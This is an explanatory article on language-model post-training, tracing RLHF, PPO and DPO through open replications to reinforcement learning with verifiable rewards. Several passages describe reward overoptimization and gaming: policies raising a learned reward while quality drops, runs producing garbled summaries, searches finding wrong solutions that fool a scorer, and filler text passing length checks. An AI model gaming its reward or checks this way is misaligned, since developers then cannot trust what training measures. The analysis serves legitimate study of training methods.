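# From open RLHF replication to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

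## How RLHF works, and what a checked answer replaces

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is then trained to give answers that this network scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps most of this procedure but replaces the second network with a program that checks whether an answer is correct. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, introduced the name in *Tulu 3* (2024), its report on a family of openly released models. By then, academic and nonprofit groups had spent about two years rebuilding RLHF in public, and Ai2 drew on their code and findings. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, counts OpenAI's o1 and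 DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to use RLVR-style training successfully.

Both methods belong to post-training, which covers everything done to a language model after pretraining. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in documents from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that continuing a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. Their InstructGPT models, built at OpenAI, set the pattern for most later RLHF. Their labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

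### The three steps

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It generates an answer y by sampling one token at a time until it draws an end marker. The probability of the whole answer, π(y|x), is the product of the token probabilities. An answer sampled during training is called a rollout. Two rollouts for the same prompt usually differ, and the method needs this variation because it works by making the better ones more likely.

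RLHF starts with supervised finetuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained on roughly 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining.

The second step produces the reward model. For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine answers each, and every ranking breaks up into pairs with a chosen and a rejected answer. The reward model is a copy of the SFT model whose last layer outputs a single number, r(x, y), in place of token probabilities. Its loss on one pair is

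−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, σ of the score difference is the probability that a person prefers the first answer. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. Only differences matter, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

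Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model predicted the preferences of the labelers it was trained on with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6 percent. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. The reward model therefore comes close to the accuracy the data allow, but it still disagrees with people on more than a quarter of the comparisons.

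The reinforcement learning itself is the third step, and it needs prompts but no further human labels. The policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model π_ref, normally the SFT model. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from the policy. An answer that the policy now gives with ten times its original probability contributes log 10, or about 2.3. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

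The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned only about the kinds of answers that people compared. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Without some such restraint, the result is overoptimization, where the training reward goes up while the quality it was supposed to measure goes down.

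The problem appears even without reinforcement learning. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score solutions to arithmetic problems, sampled many solutions per problem and kept the one with the highest score. Accuracy improved up to about 400 samples and then fell. They attribute the drop to a wider search eventually finding wrong solutions that fool the scoring network.

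### Proximal policy optimization

Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for the third step, as did most who followed them. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games, before it was used on chatbots. Four parts of PPO matter for what came later.

The reward model gives one score for a whole answer, which may run to hundreds of tokens, so something has to estimate which tokens helped. That is the job of the value model, a further network that predicts, at each token, how much reward the unfinished answer will still earn. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, describe the usual bookkeeping: the score arrives at the last token, and every token pays its own share of the KL penalty. The advantage of a token is the reward that actually followed minus the value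 model's prediction. A positive advantage means that things went better than expected from there on, and PPO makes that token more likely in that context. (Implementations use a smoothed version of this difference.)

The size of the change is the delicate part. PPO reuses each batch of rollouts for several updates, and Schulman and colleagues found that doing this naively often wrecks the policy. They therefore track the probability ratio, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy as it stood before the update. The quantity to maximize is

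min(ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the advantage and ε is typically 0.2. Take a token that had probability 0.30 and a positive advantage. Once the updates have raised it to 0.36, the ratio is 1.2 and raising it further gains nothing. With a negative advantage the incentive runs out at 0.24. The minimum makes the limit one-sided: if the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the full loss still counts and the next update can correct it. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1, Schulman and colleagues got an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

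Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how much the policy changes, but they measure that change from different models. Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch. This comparison resets with each batch, so many small changes can add up to a large one. The KL penalty compares the policy with the same frozen reference model throughout training.

RLHF with PPO takes a lot of memory and time. The policy, reference model, reward model and value model are four networks of a similar kind, and Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) note in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* that a training program typically has to hold three or four models in GPU memory. Generating the rollouts took more than 95 percent of PPO training time in experiments by Ivison and colleagues.

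### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids most of that cost by way of some algebra. The RLHF objective has a known best solution. For any reward r, the policy that maximizes reward minus KL penalty is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over all possible answers, which nobody can do. But Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around to express the reward through the policy: r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The reward-model loss only uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

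−log σ(β log[π(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x)])

This loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, except that the policy's own log-ratio replaces the score. Minimizing it raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, with the most weight on pairs the policy currently orders wrongly.

DPO appeals to small groups because it needs no separate reward model, no value model and no sampling during training. Running it on a file of preference pairs looks a lot like supervised finetuning. When Ai2 compared the two methods while developing *Tulu 3*, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, a factor of 14 in machine time, and the average scores were similar. Rafailov and colleagues had reported that DPO did at least as well as PPO on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion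 parameters. But DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, while PPO trains on what the current policy produces. Ivison and colleagues suspect that this difference limits exploration in DPO.

### Replacing the reward model with a check

A verifier, as the word is used from here on, is a program that decides whether an answer is correct or meets a stated constraint. It returns a fixed positive number if so and zero otherwise. (Cobbe and colleagues used the same word for their scoring network, which is a learned model and can be fooled like one.) Writing v(x, y) for its output, the objective of RLVR is

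v(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes one term in RLHF, the reward. Checking the answer replaces the reward model, so computing the reward no longer requires preference data or a network trained on it. The rollouts and the KL penalty stay. PPO can also stay, with its value model and clipping, though many later groups dropped the value model in favor of group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

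According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 team first meant to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. "Verifiable" also covers tasks that, unlike a sum, have no single right answer to look up. A programming task has countless correct solutions, but an automatic checker can test any of them by running it on known inputs.

A sample problem from Cobbe and colleagues' dataset illustrates the effect of the swap. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies each and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets 96/16 = 6. Suppose the policy gives two answers equally often. One is friendly and well laid out but counts one dozen cookies per batch instead of two, giving 48/16 = 3. The other is only "96/16 = 6". The scores and log-ratios below are invented. β is 0.05, a value that both Huang and Ivison used, and the verifier returns 1 for a correct answer.

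| | Fluent, wrong (3) | Terse, right (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score (invented) | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Verifier output | 0 | 1 |
| log(π/π_ref) for the answer (invented) | 8 | 4 |
| KL cost, β × log-ratio | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| RLHF reward after KL cost | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| RLVR reward after KL cost | −0.4 | 0.8 |

At the start of the answer, a well-trained value model would predict the average of the two outcomes, which is 1.95 under RLHF and 0.2 under RLVR. With the reward model, the wrong answer has an advantage of +0.75 and the right one −0.75, so training makes the mistake more common. With the verifier, the advantages are −0.6 for the wrong answer and +0.6 for the right one. The invented scores are a bad case, since a decent reward model would often catch an error this simple, but they are plausible. *Tulu 3* mentions that a bias toward length is common in both human and model preferences, and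 a reward model trained on such preferences can learn it.

The verifier checks only the final answer, so it gives a careful explanation ending in 6 the same credit as the bare line. It also gives full credit to a solution that reaches 6 through two errors that cancel. Cobbe and colleagues noticed solutions in their data with flawed reasoning and correct final answers.

The formula for the best policy holds for any reward, including a verifier that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In that case, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of every correct answer by the same factor, e^(1/β), relative to the incorrect ones. The proportions among correct answers don't change, so those reached by sound reasoning gain no advantage over those reached by luck. At β = 0.05 the factor is about 485 million. In theory, the trained policy would solve a problem more than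 99 percent of the time even if the reference model solved it only once in a million attempts. Actual training falls far short of this because it learns only from the rollouts it samples. If all of them are wrong, they all score zero, and the policy can't learn from the verifier which ones were better.

### GSM8K, MATH and IFEval

Three benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) come up throughout the history of RLVR. Their scoring rules are already programs, so they could also serve as rewards.

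The problem about Beth's cookies comes from the GSM8K dataset. Cobbe and colleagues had human writers create about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, roughly 7,500 for training and the rest for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. Grading is simple because every answer is a number. Ivison and colleagues, for instance, take the last number in the response and compare it with the answer key. Under that rule, a model gets no credit if it gives the right answer and then adds a remark containing a different number.

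The answer key can also be wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent of the problems contain serious errors, but one of the three samples they print appears to have one. Tina buys 36 sodas, and her party of six drinks 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 of them, which leaves 14. The printed solution adds an extra 3 to the number drunk and arrives at 11. A verifier using that key would reward 11 and reject 14.

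MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) presented 12,500 high school competition problems, 5,000 of them for testing, in seven subjects and rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The answers may be fractions, roots or pairs of expressions, so the grading program first has to find the final answer, which models usually mark with a typesetting command that draws a box around it. The program then rewrites the answer in a standard form and checks whether it exactly matches the key. *Skywork-Math* (2024) compared several grading programs and found that the extraction rules alone could change accuracy on MATH by up to 5 percent. Differences of a point or two between papers that grade differently therefore mean little, and a model trained against one such program may partly be learning the formatting that program accepts.

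The prompts in IFEval, from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), ask for a piece of writing that meets constraints a program can test, such as writing more than 400 words, including certain keywords, or replying in the data format JSON. IFEval has a small checking function for each type of constraint instead of an answer key. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025) counts 541 prompts, and *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) counts 25 constraint types.

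Papers report IFEval scores in more than one way. Prompt-level accuracy counts a response only if it meets every constraint in the prompt, while instruction-level accuracy counts each constraint separately. A response that meets two of three constraints therefore scores 0 on the first measure and two thirds on the second. Each measure has a strict version and a loose one, which ignores extra text such as an introductory "Sure, here is the answer:" before otherwise valid JSON. None of these scores measures writing quality, so 400 words of filler can pass the length check.

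## 2023 to mid-2024: what open RLHF replications built and found

Two of the strongest open chat models of late 2023, Zephyr and Tülu 2, were trained with DPO instead of reinforcement learning. *Zephyr* (2023) describes a model trained from Mistral-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, using DPO on answers ranked by AI. It outscored Llama2-Chat-70B, which is ten times as large and which Meta had trained with PPO, on MT-Bench, where another language model grades answers to a set of conversation questions. It was still unclear whether DPO would work as well on a much larger model. Ai2 tested this with Tülu 2, a series of finetuned Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, reusing Zephyr's DPO settings and publishing the weights and data.

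PPO often failed in open implementations. Huang and colleagues blame this partly on the many small implementation choices that can determine whether reinforcement learning is stable. Instruction following is also hard to grade (an answer might be 800 lines of code), and each attempt takes a long time, so mistakes take longer to find. Ivison and colleagues compared their own PPO code with four earlier implementations on eight options, such as how to initialize the value model and whether to rescale the rewards. No two of the five programs matched on all eight, and all five agreed only on rescaling the advantages within a batch.

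Two Zephyr contributors worked on this question. Shengyi Huang led a replication of a 2020 OpenAI project, and Lambert joined Ai2's comparison of PPO with DPO.

### Rebuilding OpenAI's summarization model

The 2020 project had trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Huang and colleagues, who came from Hugging Face, the Montreal institute Mila and NetEase's Fuxi AI Lab, chose the same task because summaries are short, which makes training quick, and because a bad summary usually has a recognizable fault, such as a made-up fact. They trained three models from Pythia, a family of open pretrained models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. SFT used 116,722 human-written summaries, and the reward model used 92,858 comparisons. PPO then ran for a million sampled summaries, or between eight and nine passes through the posts.

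OpenAI had tuned the learning rate separately for each of the three steps. Huang and colleagues used a single rate throughout and repeated the training with four random seeds, keeping the runs that failed. They then asked GPT-3.5 to choose the better of a model's summary and a human one, shown in random order. Their best 6.9B model won nearly 80 percent of these comparisons, and both their 2.8B and 6.9B models beat OpenAI's released 1.3B model.

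The result doesn't show that the new code is as good as the original, because the winning models are at least twice as large as OpenAI's. The better evidence is that larger models did better at every step, as OpenAI had reported. For example, from smallest to largest, the reward models picked the summary people preferred in 62.8, 66.9 and 68.9 percent of held-out comparisons.

Length complicates the win rates because PPO made summaries longer and GPT-3.5 chose longer summaries more often. Either GPT-3.5 was biased toward length or the longer summaries were better. Huang and colleagues therefore compared summaries of similar relative length, and PPO still beat SFT at every length.

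Two of the four 1B runs clearly overoptimized the reward model. Their KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85. At a β of 0.05, a divergence of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, so the reward model's score must have risen by more than that for the drift to improve the training objective. Both runs did well on that objective, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20 percent of the time, and Huang and colleagues found whole sentences run together without spaces. The 1B reward model may have been a poor guide from the start, since it agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 percent of comparisons, which is worse than guessing. The two larger reward models agreed on 73 and 77 percent.

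### Details that break PPO

*The N+ Implementation Details* lists 25 details, many of them bookkeeping. Some matter because a mistake in them doesn't stop the program from running or producing plausible-looking curves.

Huang and colleagues turned off dropout in all three steps. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random part of the network on each pass, so two passes over the same text give slightly different token probabilities. This causes problems for PPO, which compares probabilities from different passes. Before the first update on a batch, the current policy is identical to the policy that wrote the batch, so every probability ratio should be exactly 1. But if dropout gives a token a probability of 0.30 on one pass and 0.37 on the next, the ratio is 1.23. That is past the usual clipping limit of 1.2, so noise alone stops PPO from further raising the probability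 of a good token. The same noise makes the KL penalty unreliable.

Another detail is the choice of padding token. GPUs process text in rectangular batches, so the program fills up shorter answers with padding tokens and leaves these out of the loss. Developers commonly used the marker that ends an answer as padding, so the loss also left out the real end marker and the model never learned to stop. Huang and colleagues gave padding its own token, and their trained models learned to end their summaries.

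The distinction between padding and the end marker also affects the reward. A reward model outputs a number at every token, but its training loss uses only the number at the end marker. The other numbers are meaningless and nearly always negative. For one summary that Huang and colleagues print, the outputs go as low as −7.04 before reaching 0.65 at the end marker, and a program that read the score two tokens too early would get −1.83. Their code finds the end marker by looking for the first padding token and stepping back one. If padding and the end marker were the same token, this search would land one position too early.

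A summary that hits the length limit (53 tokens here) without an end marker has no valid score. Huang and colleagues assign it −1, which also discourages rambling. This works as a penalty only if ordinary answers score higher, but a 6.9B reward model gave two SFT summaries in their paper −3.4 and −4.0. Ivison and colleagues used a penalty of −10.

Both groups also started the value model as a copy of the reward model. Huang and colleagues expect this to improve PPO's early updates and reduce how far the policy drifts. After training, the value model works like a reward model for partial text.

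Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch, but Ivison and colleagues found that more than one pass destabilized training, and by default made a single update per batch. With a single update, the current policy is always the one that generated the batch, so the ratio is always 1 and clipping never takes effect. Their PPO was therefore simpler in practice than the formula suggests, although it kept the value model.

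Huang and colleagues also tested the log-ratio that DPO uses in place of a reward model's score. They trained DPO models on the same comparisons as the reward models, in the same order, and measured how often the log-ratio picked the preferred summary. It did worse than a separate reward model at all three model sizes and for all four seeds. One cause they suspect is that a reward model can change its score easily through its last layer, while DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to get the same effect.

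Huang and colleagues also compared summaries from the finetuned 1B models, token by token, with what the pretrained model would have written at each point. Most tokens were the pretrained model's top choice. Finetuning mainly changed how summaries began and ended, and they conclude that the ability to summarize came mostly from pretraining.

### Software for four networks

To train the 6.9B policy, Huang and colleagues had to move the reference and reward models from GPU memory to CPU memory. Groups that didn't want to write such code used ready-made packages. The best known was TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), which Hugging Face has published since 2020. Lambert, Tunstall and Shengyi Huang all worked on it. TRL let anyone with a model in Hugging Face's format run PPO, and later DPO, without first building a training program.

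TRL was less suited to large models. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenRLHF* that TRL and similar packages placed all four networks on the same GPUs. To make them fit, TRL either merged the policy and value model into one network or trained only a small set of added weights. Hu and colleagues warn that both can make the trained model worse. Huang and Ivison both started the value model from the reward model, which a merged network rules out. Hu and colleagues' account is not neutral, because they make a competing package and their comparison table credits it with every feature listed.

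Sampling was the main bottleneck. Hu and colleagues found that generating rollouts took 80 percent of PPO training time in a test with a 7B model. To produce a single token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, but it does little computation with them. Generating many answers at once lets the GPU use each read for all of them, but this takes more memory, and little is free when four networks share a GPU.

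OpenRLHF gives the networks separate GPUs instead and coordinates them with Ray, a package for distributing work over many machines. It samples with vLLM, a package for running trained language models quickly, and trains with another package, DeepSpeed. After each update, OpenRLHF copies the policy's new weights to vLLM. For a 7B model on 16 GPUs, Hu and colleagues assigned four to the policy, four to the value model, two each to the reference and reward models, and four to sampling.

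With this arrangement, a round of PPO on 1,024 prompts took 471 seconds, against 855 with DeepSpeed-Chat, a package that shares GPUs. Sampling time fell from 590 to 263 seconds, while training time rose from 126 to 171, presumably because fewer GPUs were working on it. With 70B models on 32 GPUs, a round took 4,489 seconds instead of 10,407. Hu and colleagues ran these tests themselves, but they tuned DeepSpeed-Chat and fixed some of its bugs first. Their comparison of algorithms is much less informative. PPO beat the SFT model on 63.5 percent of 160 prompts and DPO beat it on 60.1 percent, with a standard error of 3.8 points on each figure, so the difference could easily be chance.

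### Training on slightly old rollouts

When sampling and training run on separate GPUs, each set sits idle while the other works. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) runs both at the same time, so the training GPUs update the policy on the previous batch of rollouts while the sampling GPUs generate the next one. The drawback is that the policy learns from answers written by a version of itself that is one update old. Training on data from a policy other than the current one is called off-policy learning. Noukhovitch had worked with Shengyi Huang on the summarization replication, and this time Ai2 was among the institutions involved.

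Noukhovitch and colleagues returned to Reddit summarization to test how much staleness training can tolerate. A large reward model from the replication stood in for human judges, both labeling the training comparisons and deciding the final win rates. The policy generated N batches at once and then trained on them in order, so at N = 64 the last batch was 63 updates old when it was used. PPO worked best at N = 1, was nearly as good at N = 2 and got steadily worse after that. Online DPO, in which the policy writes two answers to a prompt, the reward model ranks them and the policy trains on the ranked pair with the DPO loss, was the least affected. It was the only method that learned much at N = 64. Old data hurt larger policies less, but larger reward models didn't help.

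Based on this evidence, Noukhovitch and colleagues limited the delay to one update. In a chatbot test with Llama 3.1 8B, the synchronous and asynchronous versions both won 57.2 percent of comparisons with human-written answers, and the asynchronous one took 38 percent less time.

The April 2025 version of the paper also includes a test on GSM8K that needed no reward model. An answer earned 1 if it matched the answer key and 0 otherwise. A model with 1 billion parameters solved 40.3 percent of the test problems before reinforcement learning, 52.2 percent after synchronous training and 52.6 percent after asynchronous training. Asynchronous training took 129 minutes, compared with 218 for synchronous training. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this 68 percent faster and suggest that asynchronous training may suit reasoning even better than chat. But the 68 percent is an increase in speed, while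 the 38 percent they report for the chatbot is the time saved. The time saved on GSM8K is 41 percent, so the two tests give little reason to think that reasoning benefits more.

Ivison and colleagues had run into a similar trade-off. Generating answers to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64 cut PPO's running time from 60 hours to 12, but lowered the average benchmark score from 61.7 to 61.1. Sampling four answers per prompt, with 256 prompts at a time, raised the score to 61.4 but took 32 hours. They chose to keep using fresh rollouts. The value model was the weak point in their early attempts because, when it worked with stale predictions, it adapted too slowly to give the policy reliable advantages.

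Ai2 built the one-update delay into its training code and used it for Tülu 3. Lambert later described pairing Ray with a fast sampler such as vLLM as common practice in open reinforcement learning software. Longer delays are still difficult. Huang (a different Huang), Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that a handful of answers can dominate each update when rollouts are very old.

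### PPO against DPO on Tülu 2

By mid-2024, open groups could run PPO reliably, but it was unclear whether PPO was worth the extra effort when DPO required much less compute. Ivison and colleagues studied this question with Tülu 2 13B, starting each run from the SFT-only checkpoint. They scored the models on 11 benchmarks in six categories: factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The SFT model averaged 56.8.

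Ivison and colleagues first compared data, using DPO each time to train on 14 public preference datasets. The average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 grades answers from many models on separate qualities such as helpfulness. The worst came from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare anonymous chatbots. Training on the volunteers' votes from 2024 lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, and Ivison and colleagues suggest that these volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. None of the 14 datasets changed the factuality score by more than a point.

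The quality of the judgments mattered more than the quality of the answers. Ivison and colleagues built three 10,000-prompt subsets of UltraFeedback, using answers from strong, middling or weak models, and GPT-4 decided which answers were better. The average scores differed little, at 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively.

The comparison of algorithms used five datasets, with the larger ones cut to the same size. Each dataset was used once for DPO and once for PPO. PPO's reward model was trained on the same pairs as DPO, and its prompts came from the same dataset.

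| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on a website) | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (volunteers) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF (human annotators) | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar (AI judgments) | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback (AI judgments) | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. Ivison and colleagues report that this advantage is statistically significant, but it is small compared with the effect of the data. PPO was also much slower, taking three days on UltraFeedback plus about 10 hours for the reward model, compared with 9 hours for DPO.

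PPO's average gains over DPO in safety and reasoning depend largely on single datasets. On average, PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The safety gain comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets taken together, PPO was slightly less safe. Most of the reasoning gain comes from Nectar, which also accounts for much of the loss in truthfulness. The coding gain is more consistent, with PPO scoring higher on every dataset.

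The PPO models were far more likely than the DPO models to write out their reasoning step by step on math and reasoning problems, even without an example in the prompt. Ivison and colleagues think this may explain the PPO models' better reasoning scores.

The advantage of PPO also held on a newer base model. With Llama 3 8B, DPO averaged 64.1, PPO 64.9 with an 8B reward model, and PPO 65.8 with a 70B one. (A sentence in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* has DPO ahead on Llama 3, but the results table shows the opposite.)

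### Better reward models, similar policies

If PPO is only as good as its reward model, a better reward model should produce a better policy. Ivison and colleagues tried two improvements. They replaced the 13B reward model with a 70B one, and they replaced the UltraFeedback training data with a mixture of six datasets totaling about 260,000 comparisons, including some of math solutions.

They first tested the four resulting reward models directly, with RewardBench and a best-of-16 test. RewardBench contains pairs of answers and measures how often a reward model scores the better one higher. In the best-of-16 test, Tülu 2 writes 16 answers to each question, and only the one the reward model picks is evaluated. They then used each reward model for PPO, always with UltraFeedback prompts.

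| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM8K after PPO | Average of all benchmarks after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

(The best-of-16 average covers only the benchmarks with longer written answers, so it isn't comparable with the last column.)

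All three alternatives scored higher than the 13B UltraFeedback reward model on both direct tests, but only one produced a better policy. The 13B mixture model had the highest RewardBench score, 18.8 points above the UltraFeedback model of the same size, yet the policy trained with it was slightly worse. Increasing the UltraFeedback reward model from 13B to 70B parameters raised the policy's GSM8K score by 5 points but its overall average by only 0.6, with hardly any difference outside math.

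GSM8K is the clearest case of PPO achieving only part of the improvement that a reward model made possible. Tülu 2's accuracy was 46.0 percent before PPO, and 67.5 percent when the 70B mixture reward model picked the best of 16 answers. So Tülu 2 could write correct solutions, and the reward model could recognize them. But PPO with the same reward model raised accuracy to only 51.5 percent. The prompts may partly explain this, since PPO in this experiment used general requests rather than school arithmetic.

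These differences call for some caution. Every GSM8K accuracy in the paper's tables is a multiple of 0.5, which would fit a test of 200 questions, though Ivison and colleagues say only that they used the GSM8K test set. If it was 200, the gain from 53.0 to 58.0 is ten questions, and each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 70B UltraFeedback model also beat the 13B one in the best-of-16 results, by 67.0 percent to 60.5, so the larger model probably is better at math. But the runs with larger reward models also used a lower KL penalty, with β at 0.0325 instead of 0.05, so the size of the reward model wasn't the only thing that changed. Ivison and colleagues had found that the lower penalty suited the 70B models but not the 13B ones.

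Longer training raised scores on one benchmark and lowered them on others. Ivison and colleagues trained their best setup for three passes over the prompts instead of one. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, kept rising to the end. The extra training lowered scores on two benchmarks graded by a program. IFEval, which checks whether answers meet given constraints, peaked after about half a pass, and GSM8K peaked after one. Lowering the KL penalty had a similar effect, raising the AlpacaEval 2 score and lowering the GSM8K score. Ivison and colleagues point out that the reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences, so optimizing it harder naturally produces answers that GPT-4 rates highly.

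### Practicing on math prompts

Since PPO needs only prompts, a group can choose ones that match the skill it wants to train. Ivison and colleagues used each of the four reward models to train policies on three sets of prompts: questions from the GSM8K training set, math-related prompts they had collected from several sources, and a random sample of UltraFeedback.

With a 70B reward model, using the GSM8K questions as prompts raised accuracy on the GSM8K test from 46 percent to as much as 62 percent, a gain too large to put down to chance even on a test of 200 questions. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, both sets of math prompts led to worse results than UltraFeedback's own prompts. Ivison and colleagues suspect that a small reward model generalizes poorly to kinds of prompts it didn't see in training. The collected math prompts also caused problems for the 70B UltraFeedback reward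 model, even though it did well with the GSM8K questions.

Adding math to a general recipe was less successful. Ivison and colleagues mixed 20,000 math and 20,000 coding prompts into UltraFeedback, then cut the combined set back to the original size. For the best 13B policy, the average score fell from 62.8 to 62.4 and GSM8K from 58.0 to 56.5. The mixed prompts hurt Llama 3 8B much more, lowering its reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6 and its average from 65.8 to 58.9.

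These results suggest that a learned reward is a fragile way to teach math. Training a 13B policy well on school arithmetic took a 70B reward model, and the outcome depended on whether the prompts suited the reward model. A program that compares numbers avoids both problems because it needs almost no compute and works equally well on any question with a correct answer key. The GSM8K training questions come with answers, but Ivison and colleagues used only the questions and had the reward model score the responses. Five months later, the Tülu 3 team, which included several of the same people, used the answers in training as well.

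But none of the experiments used a checker as the reward, so they don't prove that checking answers works better. The best GSM8K result, 62 percent, came from a learned reward. The experiments also don't show that learned rewards had reached their limit. The study covered one family of finetuned models on two base models, and Ivison and colleagues note that they never collected new judgments on the policy's answers as it changed, which would have kept the reward model up to date. No simple program could have replaced the reward model for most of what the 11 benchmarks measure, such as whether an answer is truthful or harmless.

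## 2022 to 2024: earlier training on correct answers

Ivison and colleagues trained without GSM8K's answer key, but other groups had been training language models on checked answers since at least 2022. These groups differed in how they used correct answers to update the model, and only some used reinforcement learning in the ordinary sense.

### STaR

Datasets that pair questions with short answers are common, while datasets with worked solutions are expensive because somebody has to write them. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted to teach a model step-by-step reasoning using mostly the cheap kind. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, needs only a handful of worked examples and then runs in a loop:

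1. Show the model the worked examples and have it answer every training question, writing out its reasoning.
2. Keep the responses whose final answer matches the known one.
3. Finetune the original pretrained model on those responses.
4. Start again with the finetuned model, and stop when accuracy levels off.

This looks like supervised finetuning on data the model wrote itself, but it is also close to reinforcement learning. To increase the average reward from a verifier that returns 1 or 0, the model's weights should move in the direction given by the average, over sampled responses y, of

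reward × ∇ log π(y|x)

where ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the weights that makes y more likely. Wrong responses get multiplied by zero and drop out. Correct ones get multiplied by 1, which leaves the ordinary finetuning update. Zelikman and colleagues therefore describe STaR as an approximation of a policy gradient method, the family that includes PPO. It is only an approximation because the model always writes the response it finds most likely instead of sampling at random, and because it trains for many steps before writing new responses.

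A question the model can't solve contributes nothing to training, so the loop eventually stops making progress. To avoid this, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that leads to it, and removed the hint before training on the result.

The STaR paper tested the method on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five choices each, GPT-J's accuracy was 36.6 percent with only worked examples in the prompt, 68.8 percent after STaR without hints and 72.5 percent after STaR with hints. Finetuning GPT-J on the answers alone gave 60.0 percent, and doing the same with a version of GPT-3 about 30 times as large gave 73.0 percent. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the gain was much smaller in absolute terms, from 3.1 to 10.7 percent, and hints made little difference. GPT-J solved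 so few of these problems that the final GSM8K model trained on only 28.7 percent of them.

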